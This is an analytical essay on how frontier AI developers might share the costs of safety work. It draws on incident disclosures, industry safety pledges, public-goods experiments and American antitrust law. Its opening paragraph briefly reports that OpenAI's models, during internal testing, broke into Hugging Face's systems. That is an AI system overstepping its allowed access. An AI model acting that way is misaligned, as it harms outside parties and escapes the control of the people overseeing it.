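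Disclosures of incidents followed a similar course. In July OpenAI revealed that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed further incidents, according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*. Each may have found it easier to report its own failures after others had done so. They may also have feared that journalists or officials would discover them first.

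Openness could also bring legal trouble. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central newsletter article, describes the investigation as targeting the companies' disclosure and containment practices. A developer that reported nothing might escape such attention for a while. The more open companies could reasonably feel penalized for sharing information that helped everyone, and that burden would not appear in any shared budget.

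Fladgate reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns. Competition alone doesn't explain well why OpenAI accepted this delay without waiting for its rivals to hold back their own models. But the company had its own reasons to wait, since selling a model it couldn't reliably control might have exposed it to lawsuits and angry customers.

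### Cohere and the right to write the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the harshest criticism of the large developers. In his September 2026 essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accused a few dominant Silicon Valley companies of using fear to gain control over everyone else's standards, and called them "a cartel by any other name". He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who would write them, who could take part and whose interests they would serve.

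Gomez compared the companies' plans to the American market for credit ratings. In 1975, by his account, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms an official status but never published criteria for earning it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez added that the rating firms took payment from the companies whose securities they rated. He worried that payment would corrupt the evaluators, which is a separate concern from whether some companies pay too much.

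Cohere might not have had to pay anything, because Hassabis's proposal would exempt developers whose models fell below the benchmarks, and Cohere's might have. But Cohere could still lose business if it were exempt. Hassabis expected the "frontier" label to carry prestige, and Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, which may prefer a supplier whose models have passed an official test. It is therefore hard to separate exclusion from rule-making from competitive loss in this case.

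Gomez's complaint is also close to an objection about fairness. He might reject a standard from three large competitors but accept a similar one from a broader group, much as Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman's subjects cooperated more under rules their group had voted for.

Cohere's later behaviour fits this explanation. In November 2026 it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with nine other companies and six national governments. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when they go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies planning the standards authority, signed too.

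Cohere thus accepted duties similar to some it might face under the authority, alongside some of the same competitors. This suggests, but only weakly, that Cohere cared more about who made the rules than about the duties, because signing required little of Cohere and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration. Cohere's home government had also signed, which may have put some pressure on it.

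Gomez had supported common standards before the dispute and his September essay. Fortune (2026) reported that, after discussions among the G7 countries in June, he said leaders and AI executives largely agreed that democracies needed to coordinate on standards and regulation.

Other critics gave more weight to cost. AI Central argues that large developers' safety campaigns would burden smaller competitors with expenses that only established companies can afford. Suppose a law requires every developer to have a safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee, at a total cost of $20 million a year. A company that already has all three pays nothing extra, while a newcomer pays the full amount. This is the clearest argument about unfair burdens in the debate, but it comes from a commentator and doesn't show that any developer contributed less to safety because of such a burden.

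Large developers have tried to answer the criticism. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* advises against rules that create unnecessary barriers for startups or make today's industry structure permanent. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was still "deeply suspicious" of companies that lobbied for new rules while seeking exemptions from competition law. He warned that others could see this as "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

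Smaller developers have other ways to take part in writing standards. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join a new effort in June. The institute accredits the organisation that runs the effort. Taking part still requires staff time, which is harder for small companies to spare.

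### Objections from Meta and Nvidia

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. According to Fladgate, he argued that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace, a position he could hold without denying that AI was dangerous. In economic terms, he was treating safety largely as a private good.

That argument works best for everyday faults that lose a company money or customers, as in Tsoy's model. It is less persuasive for a catastrophe whose victims mostly have no connection to the company that caused it. If Zuckerberg believed his own argument, he would see little reason to join a shared programme even if Meta's share of the cost were small.

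Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that predictions of AI destroying humanity had no basis in science and called them irresponsible, The Straits Times reported. Someone who holds that view would see no benefit in a slowdown to prevent such a disaster, however developers divided the burden. But a slowdown could also reduce Nvidia's sales, because developers use its chips to build their models. Huang may sincerely doubt the risk, but he would have had a reason to dismiss it even if he believed it was real.

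The Los Angeles Times reported that founders and investors at an October event in San Francisco said the government's hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defence and security. They were celebrating a cost they didn't have to pay, and they don't seem to have considered fairness between developers.

### Who signed, and what they agreed to pay for

Some developers have signed one safety commitment but not another, so their signatures don't divide them simply into supporters and opponents of shared safety work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House Accord in September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Two of them, Google and Meta, did not sign the Paris call two months later.

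| Developers | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google and Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Cohere and Mistral | Did not sign | Signed |

Under the Accord, each company is responsible for its own technology and should monitor its models, have an internal team check the safeguards, hire an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to review problems. The companies don't pool money, so they have no shared cost to divide. Their individual costs may still differ, because some have more to change.

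AI Central contends that every company that signed already had these arrangements, which would make the extra cost close to zero. But later, in December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and would aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 (The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). This suggests that at least some of the companies probably had work left to do, although they may just have been formalising what they already did.

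Meta and Nvidia had opposed a slowdown but signed the Accord, which did not require one. They may have signed because it required little of them, or because they wanted to stay on good terms with President Trump, who was hostile to stricter rules. Either explanation is more likely than a sudden change of mind about the burden of safety work.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Microsoft representatives attended the White House meeting where the companies signed the Accord, but Microsoft didn't sign it. The company had helped found the Frontier Model Forum, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed Hassabis's proposal, so it wasn't opposed to shared safety work in general. The White House may never have asked it to sign.

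Google's absence from the Paris call is also puzzling, because it was helping to create the standards authority. Google may have preferred to follow the American government, which also stayed out of the declaration, or it may have disliked something in the text. One missing signature is not enough to count either company as a free rider.

Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented in London in December 2026. One of the ten principles calls for sharing the benefits and burdens of AI fairly, according to *King Charles unveiling 'human-centered' AI principles with tech giants* (2026). Another gives the companies that develop AI and those that deploy it "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

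Neither principle gives a formula. The burdens could be those AI places on workers or the environment, and "proportionate" could refer to a company's revenue, its control over a system or the harm it caused. The companies could all support the principles and still disagree about what each owed.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

Chief executives choose their public arguments partly to suit their audience. A small company is more likely to win sympathy by warning about a cartel than by admitting that a safety certificate might help its competitors. A large company can present the rules it prefers as necessary for safety. Executives may also avoid discussing costs and market position because what they say could attract the attention of competition authorities. Public statements are therefore likely to omit some of the most important motives.

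A statement is more convincing when it is awkward for the speaker. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on caution, so it had little to gain from announcing that it might not pause if competitors were close. Its admission is therefore better evidence of competitive pressure than a similar remark from a company that had never promised to pause. Huang's doubts about catastrophe suit Nvidia's business, so they are weaker evidence of his motives.

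Managers may think their company carries too much of the burden but say so only in private talks. AI developers negotiating over a standards body could also, like SEMATECH's members, exaggerate their reluctance to pay, or keep quiet about real objections until someone proposed a formula.

Surveys can reveal opinions that companies don't publish, but the questions have to be about how safety costs are shared. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and co-workers surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 98 percent agreed at least somewhat that developers of advanced AI should have third parties audit their models. A manager at an AI company could agree with that and still think a competitor should pay more for the audits.

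The planned standards authority could provide better evidence if it starts charging fees. Researchers could ask managers at member companies what they consider a fair share before the authority sets its formula, then compare their answers with what each company pays and how much staff time and access it gives. They would learn most from a company whose own bill and competitive position stayed the same while a rival's share changed.

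## Pledges, sanctions and transfers that keep members contributing

The founders of the planned standards authority will have to decide what to do about members that don't pay or say they can't. Economists and lawyers have proposed arrangements ranging from pledges that take effect only if enough others sign to laws that require developers to contribute. Some members hold back because of the cost, others because they would lose ground to rivals, distrust the other members, or believe their share is unfair. An arrangement that addresses one of these reasons may not address the others. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games, mainly with students, and none of it comes from AI developers.

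### Conditional pledges

Under an assurance contract, each member promises to pay only if enough others do. In the earlier example, a test facility costs 40 units and is worth 16 to each of four developers. A developer that pays its 10 units first may lose them if the others back out. If the contract takes effect only when all four have signed, each developer pays nothing unless the facility goes ahead, in which case it gains a net 6.

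The members still have to choose how many signatures the contract requires. If it requires all four, any member can block it and hold out for a smaller share of the cost. If it requires three, those three pay 13.3 each and still gain 2.7, but the fourth gets 16 without paying, so each member would rather be the one who doesn't sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay a small sum to everyone who signed if the contract failed. That gives people a reason to sign even when they expect it to fail, but the organiser has to risk its own money.

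An assurance contract addresses distrust among developers, but it doesn't help a developer whose costs exceed its benefits. Suppose one of the four developers must also spend 8 units adapting its models to the facility's tests. With an equal share of the facility's cost, it would spend 18 in total for a benefit of 16, so it would refuse to sign even if it fully trusted the others.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the idea to a race. Their firms pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes, and the pledge binds only if every competitor signs. In the underlying model, by Stuart Armstrong and co-workers, each firm gives up some speed to make its system safer, and the fastest firm wins. A firm's "enmity" is how bad it considers a rival's victory, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. If firms know one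 another's capabilities, the winner's safety, which is the chance of avoiding disaster, is

lead over the second firm ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. The pledge makes winning less lucrative and losing less painful, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

For example, suppose enmity is 0.8, the leader is ahead by 0.2 on a scale where complete safety sets a firm back by 1, and firms consider the donations a quarter as bad as a disaster. Payoffs run from 0 for a disaster to 1 for winning safely and keeping the whole prize. The formulas of Bova and colleagues then give these results.

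| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Each loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 44% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Even the winner does better by pledging to give most of the prize away, because the pledge makes it much more likely to have a prize. Bova and colleagues also found that joining is more often worthwhile when the race is more dangerous, and that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. Such a pledge could therefore reduce competitive loss as well as distrust. But the results come from a simple theoretical model, a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise, and a single refusal would cancel the pledge for everyone.

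Matching is another kind of conditional pledge, in which a member promises to add to whatever another member gives. In the four-developer contribution game, each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every developer, so the giver loses 0.6. If the other three each add half a unit, contributions total 2.5 units and the first developer gets back exactly the 1 unit it gave. At any higher matching rate, it gains by contributing.

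The required matching rate depends on the developer's costs. A developer that must spend 2 units of resources to deliver one unit of safety work breaks even only if each partner adds 1.33 units. The partners would still gain, because each would receive 2 units for the 1.33 it spent. However, they might complain about delivering a third more work than the developer they were matching, and that developer could reply that it was spending 50% more than any of them.

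An outside donor or a government can also match members' contributions, much as the American government paid almost half of SEMATECH's budget. This lowers the price of contributing without making competitors pay one another.

Developers would need an independent body to hold the money until the conditions were met and to check what each member gave. Contributions of money and computing time are fairly easy to verify, but a promise to match a rival's delay is harder to check, because a company could count a delay it had already planned.

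### Punishment and exclusion

Fehr and Gächter ran the contribution game with and without a chance to punish. In the version with punishment, players saw what each member had given and could then assign punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 unit, but ten points for the same target cost 30. These are the average contributions as a share of the endowment.

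| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group in all ten rounds | 38% | 85% |
| New group every round | 19% | 58% |

Players punished others even when they would never meet them again and so couldn't gain from any improvement in their behaviour. Punishment lowered earnings in the early rounds, but the loss shrank as contributions rose and fewer players needed punishing.

All the players had the same resources and costs. With unequal costs, a penalty large enough for one developer may be too small for another. If the other three developers each contribute 20 units, an ordinary developer ends with 32 if it does the same and 44 if it gives nothing, so a penalty must exceed 12 to make contributing the better choice. A developer that delivers only half a unit of work for each unit it spends ends with 28 if it spends all 20 and 44 if it spends nothing, so its penalty must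 exceed 16. The members would have to set a larger fine for the developer that already struggles most.

Members could also punish a high-cost developer by mistake. If they see only the work delivered, they can't tell a high-cost developer that spends 10 units to deliver 5 from a low-cost developer that spends 5 to deliver the same amount and keeps 15.

Some players punish the people who give the most. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on the same game, with punishment, in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished others who had given at least as much as they had, perhaps as revenge for earlier punishment or because they disliked looking less generous. Contributions averaged 18 units out of 20 in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens. Punishment can drive away contributors, and this risk is greater when members disagree about who owes what, as in the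 feuds that Nikiforakis and colleagues observed.

AI developers would have another motive to misuse punishment, since a fine on one developer helps its competitors. They would need an independent body to investigate complaints and set penalties, and a right to appeal its decisions. Small first penalties would also limit the damage from a mistake.

Members can instead exclude a free rider from the shared benefits. In a 2005 experiment by Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman, players could vote to expel group members, who then had to play in a separate, less rewarding group. Contributions rose to nearly 100 percent of endowments. Most of the increase came from the threat of expulsion, since groups expelled few people.

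Threatening to exclude a developer works only if it would rather contribute than lose access. An ordinary developer in the facility example would save 10 units by not contributing but lose a benefit worth 16. The high-cost developer would save 18 and lose the same 16, so the threat would not deter it. Expelling it would also leave its models untested, and some of the resulting danger would fall on the remaining members. Exclusion is no use for published research or an agreed delay.

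### Letting members divide the gains

Rewards, like punishment, can encourage members to contribute. In the 1920s the National City Bank in New York had each officer propose how to divide a bonus pool among the other officers, and used the average of the proposals to guide the bonuses. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described the scheme in *The Great Crash 1929*. In 2019 Dong, Falvey and Luckraz adapted it into a contribution game for three players. The experimenters multiplied the contributions, and each player then divided a third of the pot between the other two. Because players kept none of the money they divided, they had no financial reason to divide it unfairly.

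When players had equal endowments, contributions averaged 80 percent of endowments overall and 92 percent in the final round. Players mostly rewarded one another in proportion to what each had given.

Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), in *On a Mechanism that Improves Efficiency and Reduces Inequality*, repeated the experiment with unequal endowments and 324 students at two Chinese universities. The three players had either 12, 8 and 4 tokens or 14, 8 and 2. They played five rounds in which they shared the pot equally, then ten in which most groups used peer division and control groups kept equal shares. The experimenters also varied the multiplier applied to contributions.

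| Arrangement in the last ten rounds | Share of endowments given in the final round | Players who gave everything |
|---|---|---|
| Peer division: multiplier of 2.2, or 1.8 with milder inequality | 93% | 82% |
| Peer division: multiplier of 1.6, or 1.8 with stronger inequality | 61% | 43% |
| Peer division: multiplier of 1.2 | 32% | 28% |
| Equal shares: multiplier of 2.2 | 17% | 0% |

Peer division worked about as well with unequal members as with equal ones, but only when the multiplier on contributions was high enough. With lower multipliers, the richest players held back the most. When endowments were 14, 8 and 2 and the multiplier was 1.8, the poorest players gave their whole endowment in the final round and the richest gave 56 percent of theirs.

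The richest players had good reason to hold back, because players disagreed about what deserved a reward. Suppose all three players give everything at a multiplier of 1.6, which makes a pot of 38.4. If the others reward the amount given, the player who gave 14 gets back about 19. If they reward the percentage of a player's money given, each player gets 12.8 because all three gave 100 percent, so the richest player loses money by contributing. Falvey and colleagues found that players put more weight on percentages when they were poor and more on amounts when they were rich, even though roles changed at random every round and the way a player divided the pot didn't affect that player's own earnings.

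Peer division also made final earnings more equal when it raised contributions substantially. With the largest multiplier and the stronger inequality, players who started with 2, 8 and 14 tokens ended with an average of 14.2, 15.5 and 16.9 respectively. A large AI developer might object to being left barely ahead of a small one, even if it earned more than it would have alone.

Developers could use peer division for something they can split, such as time at a test facility or a bonus fund from a donor. But they would be less impartial than the students, because a developer gains when its competitor receives less. Secret ballots would make it harder to trade favours, and the group could discard the highest and lowest proposals for each member. With only four or five members, though, two allies could still skew the result.

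### Transfers and exemptions

If a member's costs are too high, the most direct remedy is to pay some of them. The facility's members can help the developer that has 8 units of extra costs in several ways. In the table, the developer's payments include those extra costs, and all gains are measured against having no facility.

| Arrangement | Each ordinary developer pays | High-cost developer pays | Each ordinary developer gains | High-cost developer gains |
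|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | 10 | 18 | 6 | −2 |
| Fees that equalise total costs | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| The others cover its extra costs | 12.7 | 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| It pays no fee | 13.3 | 8 | 2.7 | 8 |

Everyone gains under the last three arrangements. But covering all of the high-cost developer's extra costs, as the Multilateral Fund did for poorer countries, gives that developer the largest gain, and exempting it from the fee gives it three times as much as the others. Either choice would give three developers reason to complain instead of one.

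Some evidence suggests that people care about how gains are shared. Falvey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuy and Salmon in which people could approve changes that left nobody worse off but mainly benefited players who were already rich. Poorer players didn't make the choices that would have maximised their own income.

In 2007 Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin let pairs of players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to pay each other for cooperating. Cooperation was much more common with these payments. It was most likely when the two promised payments were identical, and more likely when payments narrowed the gap between the players' final earnings than when they widened it. This suggests that fees that equalise total costs would work best for the members of the facility, although a two-person game is only a rough guide.

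Transfers can also reward the wrong behaviour. If a developer's costs are high because it neglected its safety team for years, its partners would be paying for that neglect, and a developer that expected help would have less reason to become more efficient. The partners would have to separate unavoidable costs from those caused by carelessness, and the developer asking for money would know more about both than they did. A fixed payment based on typical costs would avoid some of this problem, since the developer could keep whatever it saved.

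Exemptions for small developers are simpler than transfers because nobody has to pay a competitor. They make sense when a test or a report costs about the same whatever the company's size. But a small company can still release a powerful model, or grow quickly while its rivals pay. Members could exempt small companies from fees but not from testing, and phase in the fees as a company grows so that they don't jump at a revenue threshold.

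A transfer also affects the race between developers. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, helping the more cautious of two developers sometimes made the other cut its safety spending. Giving help in kind may be safer than giving cash, because engineers lent to a company's testing team can't easily help it build a better model. Computing time is easier to divert, so a donor would have to restrict its use.

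### Votes and fair returns

Giving members a say in the rules might reduce perceived unfairness even if each member's costs stay the same. In experiments by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, people cooperated more under rules their group had chosen. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group that allowed members to punish and reward one another and a group that did not. About a third chose the first group at the start. By the end nearly everyone had joined it, and its members were contributing close to the maximum. People moved after seeing that its members earned more, so an industry body might win over reluctant companies by starting small and publishing good results.

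These players all had the same endowments. A vote is less reassuring when members differ, because a majority can push the cost onto a minority. If three small developers outvote a large one and charge it 25 of the 40 units the facility costs, for a benefit worth 16, the large developer will leave. If votes instead depend on payments, the large developer can write the rules, which is roughly what Cohere's chief executive feared. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, has a rule for this problem. When its council can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of the member countries and of countries that provide 60 percent of the money.

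Members can also vote on how to divide the gains. Falvey and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrzej Baranski in which players with equal endowments contributed to a pot and then bargained over it. One player proposed a division and the rest voted on it. Contributions averaged 85 percent of endowments in the last five rounds. Players who had given little tended to propose more equal divisions, while those who had given a lot tended to favour shares that matched contributions.

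The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real groups with unequal members in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She compared irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries, with others that had failed. In the lasting cases, people generally had to contribute in proportion to what they received. In the *zanjeras*, irrigation societies in the Philippines, a member with more shares farmed more of the irrigated land and owed more days of work on the dams and canals.

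The lasting groups also let most of the people affected by the rules help change them, monitored one another, and began with mild penalties that grew with repeated offences. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found good support for Ostrom's principles. But this evidence doesn't prove that the rules kept the groups together, because groups whose members trust one another may find it easier both to adopt fair rules and to survive.

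A farmer can see how much water reaches a field, and neighbours can cut it off. AI developers can measure hours at a test facility almost as easily and could charge for them in proportion, but they can't measure how much each of them gains from a lower chance of disaster. For work that lowers that chance, a cost-sharing rule that members helped to write may be more practical than one meant to match costs to benefits.

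### Shared liability and compulsory testing

The law could also make each developer help pay for its rivals' failures. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", under which, if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe that costs more than it can pay, the other frontier developers must cover the rest. He based the idea on American associations of insurers that protect customers when one insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from figures such as its computing power and revenue from AI products.

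Suppose developer A causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $40 billion, and the formula rates the risks of B, C and D in the ratio 3:2:1. B then owes $30 billion, C $20 billion and D $10 billion. A joint test that lowers the chance of this disaster by 1 percentage point saves B an expected $300 million, C $200 million and D $100 million. Each therefore has a financial reason to help pay for testing a competitor's model. In the contribution game, this means the rule raises their marginal return. Friedman expects them to watch one another more closely and share safety techniques, and perhaps to set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

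Nobody has tried this with AI developers. The closest example is probably the law that makes American reactor operators help pay for one another's accidents, but few of those operators competed for customers when they founded their inspection institute.

The rule could also seem very unfair, because D might owe $10 billion for A's mistake even after doing everything right. Computing power and revenue measure a developer's size better than its carelessness, so D couldn't reduce its share by being more careful unless the formula also counted safety measures. A large enough catastrophe could also bankrupt all four developers. Friedman notes one estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

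If the law requires every developer to pass the same tests before a release, no developer gains by skipping them, and a cautious company no longer has to trust its rivals' promises. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Hassabis's proposed standards body would create a similar requirement in the United States if its tests became mandatory.

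Even when every company has the same duty, meeting it can cost a small company a much larger percentage of its revenue than a large one. The small company can't leave in protest, but it can do the minimum or lobby for weaker rules, and it may stop offering voluntary help. Governments could base the charge for tests on revenue, but this would create new arguments about which revenue counts. They also need enough technical staff to run the tests. A rule adopted by only some countries doesn't affect competitors elsewhere unless it applies to every company that sells in those countries.

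### What American antitrust law allows

Developers that agree on any of these arrangements among themselves must also obey antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains that American courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal regardless of their effects. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns.

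An agreed pause is riskier because it restricts output. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which, if one developer's model is found to have a dangerous ability, the others pause similar work. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides by itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may condemn it as a restriction of output |
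| Each developer signs with the same auditor, whose findings about one lead all to pause | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers' case |
| A law requires the pause | None, because the developers are obeying the law |

Legal risk is a problem for conditional pledges because it comes from the mutual promise to stop, which is what a developer afraid of losing its lead most needs. A developer could pause alone without that risk, but doing so would be commercially expensive. Fining a member for breaking an agreed pause would probably increase the legal risk, because the fine would enforce the restriction.

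The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research ventures and standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. But Felstead points out that the protection doesn't cover limits on output. It also doesn't cover exchanges of information about costs, sales or profits unless the venture reasonably needs them. A fee based on revenue, or a payment for a member's extra costs, depends on this kind of information. Members could give their figures to an independent accountant instead of to one another.

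The two federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Department of Justice, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests new guidelines that explicitly protect joint safety research. He also suggests that Congress allow time-limited pauses that respond to specific dangers. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies asked for comments on replacement guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any when the article appeared.

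The question became urgent in September, when Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

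Officials were mostly sceptical of an exemption but open to cooperation. Besides the FTC chairman's suspicions, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports the views of two people who have led the Justice Department's antitrust division. Stanley Woodward, its head at the time, suggested existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption. Woodward also pointed to a 2014 statement that let companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

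The Justice Department was considering new guidance at the time but doesn't appear to have issued any by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or quick official answers to specific proposals. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 2021, for example, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

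Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a specific plan. The department can later change its position, and private parties can still sue. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on one private lawsuit already filed, which claims that those four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. Even if the claim fails, defending against it costs money, and the companies that talk most openly about cooperating give plaintiffs the most statements to use against them.

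### Matching the arrangement to the complaint

The arrangements differ in which causes of low contributions they can repair.

| Arrangement | High cost | Competitive loss | Distrust | Perceived unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | No | Partly, if all close rivals sign | Yes | No |
| Matching | Partly | Partly | Yes | Depends on how members measure contributions |
| Punishment or exclusion | No | Partly | Yes | Only if members accept the rule |
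| Division by peers | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Transfers and exemptions | Yes | Yes, for the member that receives help | No | Yes, or they move the complaint to another member |
| Shared control | No | No | Partly | Yes, if the complaint is about procedure |
| Shared liability | No | Partly | Partly | No, and it may add to it |
| Compulsory testing | No | Yes, among the companies it covers | Yes, with enforcement | Only if the costs seem fair |

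Most of these entries are judgements drawn from games and models, and a group will usually need more than one arrangement. For example, the four developers could build their facility under a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign, and that charges three of them 12 units each and the high-cost developer 4. Requiring all four signatures would address distrust, and the lower fee would address the fourth developer's higher costs. If they also agreed to exclude any developer that stopped paying, each would lose a benefit worth 16 units by leaving, more than its fee.

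A legal requirement is the most promising option for an agreed delay. It binds rivals equally without an agreement between them, and no transfer is likely to compensate a developer for losing its lead in a race for a very large prize.

A member's stated complaint may not be its real one, and some remedies cost more than others. A relatively cheap audit of each member's spending would show whether a developer that complains about its costs has higher costs than the others. If it does, the other members can decide how much of the difference to pay. If it doesn't, offering a vote on the formula would cost them less than a discount, and the developer's response would indicate whether it objected to the formula itself or only to the amount it had to pay.
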